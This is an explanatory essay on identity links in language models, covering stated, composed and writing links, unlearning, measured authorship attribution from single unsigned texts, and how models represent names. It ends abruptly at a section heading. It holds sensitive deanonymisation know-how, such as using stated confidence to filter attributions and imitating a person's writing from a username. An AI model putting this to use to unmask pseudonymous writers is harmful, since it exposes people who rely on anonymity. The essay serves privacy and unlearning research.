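# Removing a language model's links between pseudonyms, writing styles and real people

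## What an identity link is and how it differs from a memorised fact

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which get their values during training. Most training is pretraining, in which the developer runs a large share of the public web through the model and adjusts the weights to make each word that actually came next slightly more probable. Fine-tuning, a later and much shorter round of training on chosen examples, turns the text predictor into something that answers questions. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. A user types a prompt and the model continues it. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called visible reasoning, before they answer.

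An identity link is whatever a language model has learned that lets it treat any two of a real name, a pseudonym and a body of writing as belonging to the same person. People who write under a pseudonym may want such a link removed. Staufer (2025) points out in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that a search engine keeps an index from terms to documents, so deleting an entry breaks the connection. A language model instead spreads what it has learned across its weights, with no entries to delete and no pointers back to the source documents.

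Engineers have two main tools for changing the knowledge in a trained model. Machine unlearning removes chosen knowledge without retraining the model from scratch. It usually uses a forget set, the examples whose knowledge should be removed, and a retain set, the examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Knowledge editing is a small, targeted change to the weights intended to alter one fact. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes that editing requires a new answer, while unlearning needs no replacement. It also finds that most unlearning research deals with requests to forget particular passages of text. Requests to forget everything about a person are a newer and harder problem, because information about one person is connected to information about others.

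### Ines Varga and saltmarsh9

Suppose a nurse named Ines Varga works on a dialysis ward in a harbour town and has blogged about hospital life as "saltmarsh9" for ten years without her employer's knowledge. A language model's training data include the blog and a few pages that mention Varga by her real name.

Suppose a former friend wrote on a forum, "saltmarsh9 is Ines Varga". If the model learns the connection from that post, it has a stated link, which is an identity link written explicitly in a training document.

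Without the forum post, a model could still link the blog to Ines Varga. The blog mentions the dialysis ward, two beehives and a wrist broken in the town's half-marathon. A local newspaper once reported that Varga, a nurse, broke her wrist in that race, and a beekeepers' newsletter lists her as a member. None of these pages contains both names, but their details together fit one person. A composed link is an identity link that no document states but that follows from facts learned from separate sources.

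Models can draw this kind of conclusion, at least under favourable conditions. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on roughly 5,000 statements of the distance between "City 50337" and various known cities. They left out every known city within 2,000 kilometres and added noise to the distances. The model then did well above the baseline at identifying City 50337 as Paris, and at naming its country and typical food, without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the same statements into the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed, so the inference had probably happened during training rather than when the model was answering. A blogger like Varga is much harder to identify than Paris, because the model was trained on thousands of statements of one type about City 50337, whereas Varga has left a handful of scattered clues. Even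 on their own tasks, the researchers found the ability unreliable.

A third route needs no biographical clues. Suppose an unsigned complaint about night staffing appears on a health forum and mentions neither bees nor a half-marathon. A model that names saltmarsh9 as the author has a writing link, which is the ability to name the author of an unsigned text from its style, its subject matter or both. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested this ability with single texts, no web access and no list of candidates. The texts included 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, and Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic, named the right reviewer for 55% of them. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the model cannot have learned who wrote them from a training document and had only the reviewers'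 other traces to go on.

A writing link may lead only to a pseudonym. Some of the texts Desai and colleagues used were Reddit comments, for which the right answer was a username. Linking Varga's writing to "saltmarsh9" would expose her only if a stated or composed link also connected that pseudonym to her name.

The phone number of Varga's ward, by contrast, is a memorised string. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from web text. They gave Pythia-6.9b, an open research model, the words that came before each one, and the model reproduced 13.6% of them exactly. A memorised string appears in particular documents and nothing else in the training data implies it, so a model retrained without those documents would not have it. Particular sentences also state a stated link, but no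 sentence states a composed link or a writing link.

An identity link also reveals more about a person than an ordinary fact does. Staufer treats personal data as a triple of person, property and value, such as (Ines Varga, place of birth, Porto). A triple counts once the model has learned it well enough for someone to recover it. Removing the birthplace triple changes one answer. The value in (saltmarsh9, real name, Ines Varga) is a second name, so everything the model has learned about saltmarsh9 from ten years of posts on colleagues, illnesses and the hospital's management becomes information about Varga.

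### Memorising data and associating it with its owner

A model can hold a piece of personal data without connecting it to anyone. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) was the first paper to distinguish memorising personal data from associating it with its owner. It says a model has memorised a datum if some passage from the training data prompts the model to produce it. The model can associate the datum with its owner if an outsider could write a prompt, usually containing the owner's name, that makes the model produce it. Attackers want association, because anyone who already has the passage leading up to an email address generally has the address too.

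Huang and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of small open models, on 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a collection of a collapsed energy company's emails that was part of the models' training data. When given the 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) that preceded each address in the original text, the largest model completed 8.8% of the addresses correctly. With the plain prompt "the email address of [name] is", it got one right, and with a prompt that imitated the header of a forwarded email, it got 40. Giving it five other addresses at the same domain raised its accuracy to 37%, but a simple rule that builds addresses from people's names reached 47%. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models memorised well but were poor at associating addresses with their owners, and that the risk to any particular person was low.

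That verdict is now out of date, though parts of it have held up. The same group later tested models of up to 20 billion weights. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that association improved with model size, and also when the two items had appeared more often and closer together in the training data. The largest model recovered 3.3% of the addresses from the mail-header prompt, but still only one address from the plain prompt.

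Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, think even such numbers are too high, because a model can often work out the answer from clues in the prompt. They measure the clue by the longest run of characters that prompt *p* and target *s* have in common, as a share of the target's length:

c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|

The longest run of letters shared by the question "Who is saltmarsh9?" and the answer "Ines Varga" is "ar", two of the answer's nine letters, which gives a score of 0.22. If she had blogged as "inesv_rn", the run would be five letters and the score 0.56, because the question would already contain about half the answer. In the largest model that Luo and colleagues tested, correct email addresses had an average score of 0.90, against 0.50 for incorrect ones. Some of the "leaked" phone numbers followed a fax number that differed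 by only a digit or two. When the researchers kept only prompts with weak clues, successes fell to nearly zero in all 32 languages. Their models were old and small by current standards, so the results are limited evidence of what a frontier model has memorised, but they are still a good reason to distrust any leak that a stranger could have guessed.

Email addresses and phone numbers are close to arbitrary, however, and "who is this person?" is a more ordinary question. Shao and colleagues found that their models associated encyclopaedic facts much better than contact details. More recently, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when the prompt contains the source text leading up to it, which is close to what Huang and colleagues meant by memorisation.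 They count it as known only if the model can answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, leading models of late 2025, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without visible reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third, but with reasoning they recalled a good part of those.

So the unqualified claim that models are weak at association no longer holds. As in 2022, models can hold a fact without being able to produce it on request, and this gap is widest for obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro directly recalled 85% of the facts it had encoded from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 63% of those from the least visited. A nurse's blog is more obscure than either group of pages, so a model's failure to answer "Who is saltmarsh9?" is weak evidence that its weights hold no link.

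### Cases that strain the definitions

A model may answer "Who is saltmarsh9?" correctly and then fail on "What pseudonym does Ines Varga use?", even though identity holds in both directions. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts written with the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. The effect was weaker for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%.

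Newer models show a smaller gap between the two directions. On facts that GPT-5 had encoded, Calderon and colleagues measured 82.9% recall in the original direction and 74% in reverse, and visible reasoning cut the gap from nine points to two. Reverse questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, which suggests that the model has the connection but has trouble producing it. The model may still store the two directions separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked inside models whose training had overcome the reversal curse and found signs of a separate entry for each direction. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports a consistent result, that training on both orders of a fact made accuracy in the two directions nearly identical. For Varga, a link that works in one direction is still an identity link.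 Removing it therefore requires testing both directions, since a change that removes the link in one may leave it intact in the other.

It is less clear whether grouping texts without naming their author counts as an identity link. A model given a saltmarsh9 post and a letter that Varga signed in a nursing magazine, with the signature removed, may correctly report that one person wrote both. This is not a writing link, because the model gives no name. It is still an identity link if the ability comes from something the weights hold about this particular writer, since the two bodies of writing are then joined in the model. But the model may simply be comparing the two texts in front of it, as a forensic linguist would with letters from strangers, and then there is nothing about Varga to remove. One way to find out is to repeat the test with writers who never appeared in the training data.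 The model should still be able to group their texts by comparison, but not name them. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified none of 91 stories by authors unfamiliar to it.

A model may also confidently give a wrong name, such as saying that saltmarsh9 is Marta Lindqvist (also invented). Strong models seldom do this. Desai and colleagues found that 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers combined a wrong name with a stated confidence of at least 80%; for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, it was 5.1%. When Fable 5.2 changed its answer between repeated runs, it mostly swapped one wrong name for another, which suggests guessing. A wrong name that recurs however the question is worded is a false association, perhaps learned from a mistaken forum post, and a real problem for Lindqvist. The model may still hold the true link too, since "Ines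 Varga" could be nearly as likely an answer.

Staufer's method can check for that, because it scores candidate answers and does not rely on the one the model gives. It starts from the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a sentence, a number that gets lower as the model finds the sentence more probable. For a subject *h* and a candidate value *v*, the score is

s(h, v) = [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h, v)] − α · mean over similar names h̃ of [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h̃, v)]

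where h₀ is a neutral subject such as "This person". The first bracket measures how much more probable the value becomes when the sentence is about *h* and not about just anyone. The rest subtracts whatever boost a similar name would have given, with α setting how much to subtract. If "Ines Varga" comes out ahead of the other candidates for saltmarsh9, the model has learned the link, whatever it replies when someone asks. Staufer ran the test on 200 people and 15 models, and the associations were stronger for people with a larger presence on the web and in larger models. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, have since built an audit tool that lets people probe what models connect with their own names.

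Finally, a chatbot with web search might find the old forum post and give the answer from it. The link is then on the web, not in the weights, so unlearning would not remove it. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) deals with this danger, in which models assemble public traces into a profile. Hidden text that software adds to the prompt can also make a link seem to be in the weights. In an early run by Desai and colleagues, a command-line version of Claude quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that the account holder had written. They then moved nearly all their tests to a bare interface. Evidence for a link in the weights has to come from a model with its tools switched off and nothing about the person in its prompt.

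### After the sentences are gone

Suppose the developer deletes every copy and quotation of the forum post, as Varga might ask, and fully retrains the model. This removes the stated link, but the blog, the newspaper report and the beekeepers' newsletter are still in the training data. Nobody would have thought to put a half-marathon result in the forget set. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn generally that a fact may derive from records no one has identified, and that a convenient forget set can miss them. Varga could also take down the blog, but as Desai and colleagues observe, deleting writing from the web does not remove it from models already trained on it. The model may still be able to connect saltmarsh9 to Ines Varga after every sentence stating that link is gone.

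## How well models name the author of an unsigned text

Deleting the forum post would not remove the link between her writing style and her pseudonym either. A model trained on ten years of the blog may still name saltmarsh9 as the author of her unsigned complaint about night staffing. Researchers have measured how often models can do this and for which authors.

For a long time it was hard to tell this ability from memorisation. *Looking for the Inner Music* (Hicke and Mimno, 2025) tested Llama-3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on sentences of 20 to 50 words from novels that 27 authors wrote between 1839 and 1937. The model named the right author for 33% of the sentences. It did far better with famous authors, and was right for 88% of the sentences by Charles Dickens but 1.3% of those by Marie Corelli, a Victorian bestseller few people read today. After fine-tuning on other labelled sentences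 by the same authors, it was right for about 61% overall.

Hicke and Mimno saw two ways the original model could have identified the authors. It might have memorised the novels along with their authors' names, or it might have matched each sentence to a profile of the author's style. They assumed that the model had no such profiles and took its success as a sign of memorised text. Tests on old novels cannot really show which explanation is right, because the web is full of copies that carry the author's name. A test that could would need texts that no model could have seen with a name attached.

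### One text and no list of candidates

The 15,136 peer reviews that Desai and colleagues used are texts of this kind, because neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names were ever public. They are the work of 3,342 reviewers for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Hal Daumé III, who had been a program co-chair of the conference, was the only one of the researchers to handle the reviews.

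Desai and colleagues added a smaller set of 398 reviews that six researchers contributed from their own files. They also collected 3,143 public texts that appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone can look up who posted these texts, but Opus 5.5 cannot have learned this because it was finished before they appeared.

In every test the model received one text and returned one name, with its reasons and a confidence level. The models had no web search or candidate pools, both of which Lermen and colleagues had used earlier in 2026 to match accounts across platforms. The researchers removed bylines, reviewers' names and any Reddit comment that contained its author's username, but kept citations. Besides the two Claude models and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, they tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The table gives the percentage of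 texts for which each model named the right author.

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Argon | Sol | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Reviews from six researchers | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Public journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| Papers on language technology | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
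| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

For the ICML reviews, the researchers accepted a shortened first name or a missing middle name. Fable 5.2 would have scored 50% if they had required an exact match. For papers, they counted any co-author as correct. The public reviews look hard partly because an AI-writing detector labelled about half of them as AI-written. On the others, Fable 5.2 named 39% of the reviewers.

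The raw accuracies also understate how exposed people are, because the better models' stated confidence is a rough guide to whether they are right. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. Someone who ignored the rest would seldom get a wrong name. Giving Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers also raised its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

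### Who gets named

Varga's situation is closest to that of the Reddit users, who write under pseudonyms and are mostly not famous. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of comments, and it was right much more often for accounts that had been more active in the same forum over the previous year. It was right for 2% of comments from accounts with no other posts or comments there in that time, 13% for accounts with 1 to 50, 33% for 51 to 200, 54% for 201 to 500, and 69% for more than 500. Fable 5.2 named 26% of the users at least once, which is lower than the 31% of comments because busy accounts also wrote more of the comments.

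Accuracy also varied by forum. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train on more of the programming forums because the text improves their models' coding. If so, a nurse's blog may be harder to trace to its author than a programmer's, even if the writing is equally distinctive.

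Outsiders cannot look up how much of a person's writing a model saw in training, and posting activity is only a proxy for it. The researchers found a better proxy by giving each model only a name or username and asking it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0, and for 76% of those by people it rated 3. When the researchers compared a Reddit account that Opus 5.5 could identify with one that it could not, the identifiable account had the higher familiarity rating about 89% of the time and was the more active one 78% of the time. One model's ratings also predicted which authors another model would recognise.

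This finding is useful for removal because it ties the ability to particular people. If a model relied only on a general skill at reading style, its familiarity with a name should make little difference. The familiarity rating misses too much to serve as a quick check on whether unlearning has worked. Gemini 4 Argon correctly attributed 126 Reddit comments, and 70 of those came from accounts it had rated below the midpoint of the scale, so a model could give "saltmarsh9" a low rating and still recognise her posts.

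### When the model gives no name

Longer reasoning also improves accuracy, mostly for people who are slightly familiar to the model. Desai and colleagues tested models on 442 Reddit comments from 216 accounts at several levels of reasoning effort. Fable 5.2 named about 90% of the very familiar accounts at every level. For accounts it rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest effort to 38% at the highest, with most of the gain at the top setting. Among accounts for which it gave valid answers at both the lowest and highest effort, accuracy rose from 8% to 44%. This group had only 19 accounts, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but Opus 5.5 and Argon showed the same pattern with smaller gains. Fable 5.2 named none of the completely unfamiliar accounts until the highest setting, where it named 8%.

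Calderon and colleagues found the same with encyclopaedic facts. A model could therefore pass a test at low effort and still name Varga at high effort. A model might have learned only a little about a blogger with a readership as modest as hers.

A refusal is even weaker evidence. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through the application programming interface (API), which software uses to send requests to a model, and for 323 of them through Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line tool for programmers. A closer comparison used 500 public reviews and 500 Reddit comments, with Claude Code's instructions and tools switched off. Fable 5.2 declined 14 of the reviews through the API and 268 through Claude Code. Its refusals usually cited the harm of naming the wrong person, and those for Reddit comments rarely mentioned anonymity.

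Both routes lead to the same model, so the link is still in the weights even though Claude Code is more cautious. That caution offers some protection, because a curious colleague of Varga's might give up after a refusal. But a developer would be wrong to report the refusal as successful unlearning.

### Style and subject matter

Anyone trying to remove a model's link between a person and their writing needs to know how much the link depends on style and how much on subject matter. If a method obscured only Varga's style, the model could still identify her by her subjects.

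Academic authors often reveal their identity by citing their own work. Reviewers did this in 106 of the 1,559 public reviews, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of those, compared with 17% of the others. Because so few reviews contained self-citations, they account for only about a quarter of its correct answers on the public reviews. Self-citations probably also helped it identify some of the ICML reviewers.

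Desai and colleagues also tried to measure how often a model could identify an author from topic alone. They used 34 recent papers that the detector classed as written without AI help. Opus 5.5 named one of the authors for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text.

The rise from 53% to 76% does not isolate the effect of style, because the two tasks were different. With keywords or an abstract, Opus 5.5 had to name two researchers who work on the problem, one senior and one early in their career, and was told that the question was not who wrote the paper. With the full text, it had to name the likely authors. A model given the first task may well name the best-known person in the field, even if it could make a better guess at who wrote the abstract. The full text also contains more subject matter and many citations,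 as well as more of the author's style. The whole difference is eight papers. Still, the result shows that an abstract is often enough to find an author, even when the model is not asked for one.

Topic helped much less in identifying reviewers. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review, compared with 28% from the review itself. The wording of the question again differed, but the gap is wide and makes sense, because many people could review a given paper. However, the abstract doesn't show the reviewer's own concerns, so the gap may come from the reviewer's favourite objections and references as much as from phrasing.

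Rewriting the texts comes closer to separating style from content. The researchers had Argon reword each text twice to disguise the author's style while keeping the content, then tested Opus 5.5 and Argon on the results. On the reviews from six researchers, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%. On Reddit comments, Opus 5.5 fell from 17% to 10%. Accuracy fell least on papers and stories, with Opus 5.5 going from 35% to 31% on papers. So the models seem to rely heavily on wording to identify who wrote a review, but only a little for research papers, where the ideas are distinctive. The separation is imperfect because a rewrite can also drop a detail that helps identify the author.

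Familiar authors were harder to hide. Among 34 stories whose authors Opus 5.5 rated very familiar, it named the author in 32 cases from the originals and in an average of 27.5 from the rewritten versions. If Varga had run her complaint through a chatbot before posting it, she would have been less likely to be named, but the complaint would still have mentioned the dialysis ward, which could help identify her.

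### From a correct name to a stored profile

The unpublished reviews support an argument about what models hold in their weights. It has four premises:

1. The text is new to the model.
2. No document that the model could have read says who wrote this text.
3. The model has no other source of help, such as web search, a list of candidates or details of the user's account.
4. It names the writer far more often than guessing would.

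The conclusion is that the model's weights hold a profile of the writer, meaning information that fits the text and leads to the writer's name.

It is hard to dispute that the texts and their authorship were new. A few reviewers might have shared their reviews privately or posted them somewhere obscure, but half of the 15,136 would not have. The later public texts provide another check, and Opus 5.5 still named the writers of 17% of Reddit comments posted after its release. The researchers also controlled for outside help by running these tests through a bare interface. The point most open to dispute is what counts as guessing.

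A model that identified a review's topic and guessed among the people who work on it would reach 55% accuracy only if it could narrow most reviews down to one or two people. *Experiments with the ICML 2020 peer-review process* (Stelmakh, 2020) reports that the conference had 4,990 submissions and 3,931 reviewers and area chairs. If the 3,342 reviewers in the sample were split evenly into a hundred specialities, each would have about 33 people, and a random guess within the right one would be correct 3% of the time.

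Evidence is mixed on how well models can tell apart experts in the same area. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models the title and abstract of a recent paper and five possible authors, made up of the true author and four other experts in the area. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, ranked the true author first 42% of the time, compared with 11% for 20 graduate researchers. Picking at random would score 20%, so the comparison with people makes the model look better than it is. Gloire and Mitra also measured how often the true author was on a shortlist of the names that together made up half of the model's confidence. When they chose the other four experts to match the author's research most closely, the shortlist averaged 2.78 names and included the author 51% of the time, compared with 56% for a random shortlist of that size.

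An older model with only an abstract could not separate the closest specialists. That fits the specialist objection and is a reason to doubt that subject matter alone explains the ICML result. A full review gives a much newer model more information. Gloire and Mitra argue that their signal comes from how researchers frame problems, not from style, but abstracts are in the authors' own words, so their test cannot rule out style.

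The objection affects what the profile contains more than whether it exists. If a model names a reviewer using information about who works on a narrow problem, it has still connected an unsigned text to a name, and the reviewer is just as exposed. That counts as a writing link, which by definition can rest on subject matter.

Models may also be guessing famous names and sometimes getting them right by luck. They do identify famous authors more often. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models who had said or written thousands of quotations, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of Google results for the author's name. Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in fiction. Fable 5.2 named every author with more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a site for readers, but named the writer of 4% of stories by people with no profile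 there.

Fame could raise accuracy because models have read more by famous people, which would support the argument. It would undermine the argument only if models guessed famous names regardless of the text. Such a model would often make confident errors, but Fable 5.2 did not. On the ICML reviews, how often Fable 5.2 recognised a reviewer had almost no correlation with the reviewer's citation count (0.11). It correlated more strongly with how many times the reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in a large open collection of web text (0.31). The Reddit users are not famous outside their forums.

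Models do have fallback names, though, and these need not be famous. When Hicke and Mimno fine-tuned their models, the wrong answers were concentrated on a few authors. One of the most common was George Gissing, among the less famous of the 27 authors. A model that gives the same name for everyone's texts can appear to recognise that particular person's writing.

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper described a test of Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest model, in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. She gave the model 125 words from an unpublished column, and it named her. It also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years before. She got the same answer for the column through the API and from a friend's computer. The model failed on drafts by friends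 who publish little under their own names, but it sometimes named other people in the same social circle, including Piper.

One reader objected that Piper is known for asking chatbots to guess authors, so the model might have learned that "Kelsey Piper" is a good answer to such requests. The model wrongly gave her name for one of her friends' drafts, which gives the idea some support. Testing it would require giving the model many drafts by other people and counting how often it named Piper. Another reader suspected that saved settings had influenced the answer. When that reader tried to repeat the test, the model at first named writers listed in their own saved preferences. After they deleted the list, it repeatedly named Piper.

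The topic of the application essay could also have pointed to Piper, because it described competitive debating, which she had written about. Her experience is a striking example of the ability, but one well-known person's case cannot show how common it is. The ICML reviews are much less vulnerable to a model guessing the same name by default, because no single name could be right for more than a tiny fraction of the 3,342 reviewers.

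Piper also noticed that the models often gave nonsensical reasons for their answers, and thinks they made them up afterwards. Some evidence does support the models' explanations. Desai and colleagues used Argon with web search to check outside facts that four models, not including Fable 5.2, had mentioned when explaining their answers on 2,000 ICML reviews. Argon found 96% of the 5,414 claims it could assess to be accurate. Fable 5.2 also tended to remark on earlier research or technical reasoning when its answer was right, and on the review's layout when it was wrong.

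But an explanation can be true and still have nothing to do with how the model arrived at the name. Once a model has picked a reviewer, it can easily list true facts about that person. The argument for a stored profile still holds, because it relies only on the names, but the explanations are weaker evidence of whether the model identified the reviewer from style or content.

It is also unclear from this argument what form the profile takes. It could be a single pattern that the text triggers, or separate facts that the model combines into a name while it reasons. The results on reasoning effort suggest some of each, because Fable 5.2 needed little reasoning to name people it had a lot of information about and much more to name people it had little information about. If the information is scattered, it will be harder to find and remove.

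### From a name to the writing

Desai and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, giving Opus 5.5 a username and the name of a forum, with no samples of the person's writing, and having it write two comments in that person's style. They then gave it the imitations as unsigned texts. Among 166 accounts that it both rated as familiar and had identified from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the person it had imitated for 74 (45%). The figure was 4% for familiar accounts that it had failed to identify, and zero out of 149 for accounts that were neither familiar nor identified.

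Models from a year or two earlier imitated ordinary people poorly, even when given examples of their writing. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and other models five samples from each of 400 authors. The models imitated news articles and emails fairly closely, but their blog and forum posts tended to sound generic. The two results are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues judged the imitations with separately trained classifiers, while Opus 5.5 judged its own. An imitation could also pass by mentioning the person's favourite subjects without sounding like them, and a human reader might not be fooled.

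Even so, the pattern is hard to explain unless the model's weights link the username to how that person writes or what they write about. A model with a strong link could produce a new saltmarsh9 post from the pseudonym alone, which would help anyone who wanted to pass off invented posts as Varga's. A test of removal therefore also has to check what the model writes when given the pseudonym, because a model that no longer names saltmarsh9 when it reads her posts might still be able to write one.

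## How a model represents a person and joins separate sources

A model that can imitate saltmarsh9 when given only the username must have something in its weights that connects the username to the writing. It might hold one profile that the real name, the pseudonym and the writing all lead to, or it might hold many separate associations. The answer affects what a developer would have to change to remove an identity link. Researchers have studied this question mostly by looking inside small models as they process the names of famous people and places.

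### From a name to a fact

A model first splits its prompt into tokens, so "Ines Varga" might become "Ines", "Var" and "ga". Each token starts out as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers that keep adding to it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe one layer's work roughly as

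x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where x(i, ℓ) is the vector for token *i* after layer ℓ. The attention term *a* brings in information from earlier tokens. The term *m* comes from a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time and can add information that the model learned in training. After the final layer, the model uses the vector of the prompt's last token to predict the next word.

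These models process text from left to right, so the vector for "Ines" in "Ines Varga" contains no information from "Varga". The vector for a name's last token is the first that can include information from the whole name.

Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, models from 2019 and 2021, on about 1,200 prompts each that the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They took the vector at the last token of the name and listed the 50 words most strongly associated with it. In the upper layers, close to half of those words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. When they instead averaged the name's starting vectors, before any layer had processed them, the share was only 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J. The researchers traced the increase mainly to the early MLPs.

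One of their examples involves an alias. For "Iron Man", the words GPT-2 scored highly included "Marvel", "armor", "Tony" and "Stark". Tony Stark is the character's real name, so the alias alone had brought up the real name before any request for it. If a model strongly linked saltmarsh9 to Ines Varga, her name might also come up at the last token of "saltmarsh9", along with words about dialysis and bees.

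The model still has to select the attribute that answers the prompt. Geva and colleagues studied the order of the steps involved by blocking the last token of the prompt from reading particular earlier tokens. Blocking the words that specify the attribute, such as "is owned by", lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%. Blocking the name lowered it by up to 60%, and this effect came in later layers. So the last token first receives information about which attribute is needed, then extracts that attribute from the name's vector. Attention extracted the attribute in about 70% of cases.

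This account describes small models that were already old in 2023, and it does not fully apply to other families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLPs are important for recalling facts in GPT-type models, but found that Qwen models, a Chinese open-weight family, rely more on attention. This matters for knowledge editing because some editing methods depend on facts being stored in the MLPs.

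### How a model recognises a name

Models also have an internal signal for whether they can recall facts about a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal with sparse autoencoders, which break a vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active for athletes or films the model could recall facts about, and others for those it could not.

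Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give the usual way to find these features. For each feature *j* in layer ℓ, they compute

s(ℓ, j) = r_known(ℓ, j) − r_unknown(ℓ, j)

where r_known is the share of known names that activate the feature and r_unknown is the share of invented names that do. They read the activity at the last token of each name. A score near 1 marks a feature that responds to almost every known name and almost no invented one, and a score near −1 marks the opposite.

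When Ferrando and colleagues changed the features' activity, they changed whether a chat model refused to answer and disrupted the attention that normally carries a name's attributes to the end of the prompt. So a model could have information about saltmarsh9 and still reply that it has never heard of the blogger if it failed to recognize the name.

However, the features do not indicate who someone is. They could mark both "Ines Varga" and "saltmarsh9" as known names even if the model has no link between them.

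### Evidence for separate, one-way associations

An entity representation is the pattern of internal activity a model uses to represent a particular person or thing. If "saltmarsh9", "Ines Varga" and "the beekeeping nurse who broke her wrist in the half-marathon" all produce roughly the same pattern, the model has a shared representation of one person, and whatever it learned under one label is available under the others. Alternatively, each label may bring up its own list of attributes, so "Ines Varga" might be on the list for "saltmarsh9" without "saltmarsh9" being on the list for "Ines Varga".

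The reversal curse is the classic evidence for one-way associations. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) points out that in the original experiment, the correct name was no more probable than a random word when the prompt reversed the order of name and description used in the training sentences. If training had merged the name and the description into a single representation, the correct name should have been at least slightly more probable.

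In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the reversal curse persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens, because a large share of facts are rare however much text there is. A rare fact may appear in only one order. They greatly reduced the problem by also training on text with the word order reversed and the names left intact.

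One-way storage seems to result from left-to-right training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, with GLM, which learns by filling in blanks and can use the text on both sides. After both had trained on facts in one order, GLM answered about 80% of the reversed questions and Llama answered none.

Newer models answer most reverse questions. But Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs of a separate entry for each direction in models that had overcome the reversal curse, so good answers in both directions do not prove that a model has a shared representation. Recall also still depends on names, as Maharjan and Liu (2026) found in *ShadowBench*, where GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled less about people when a description replaced the name.

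### Evidence for a shared representation

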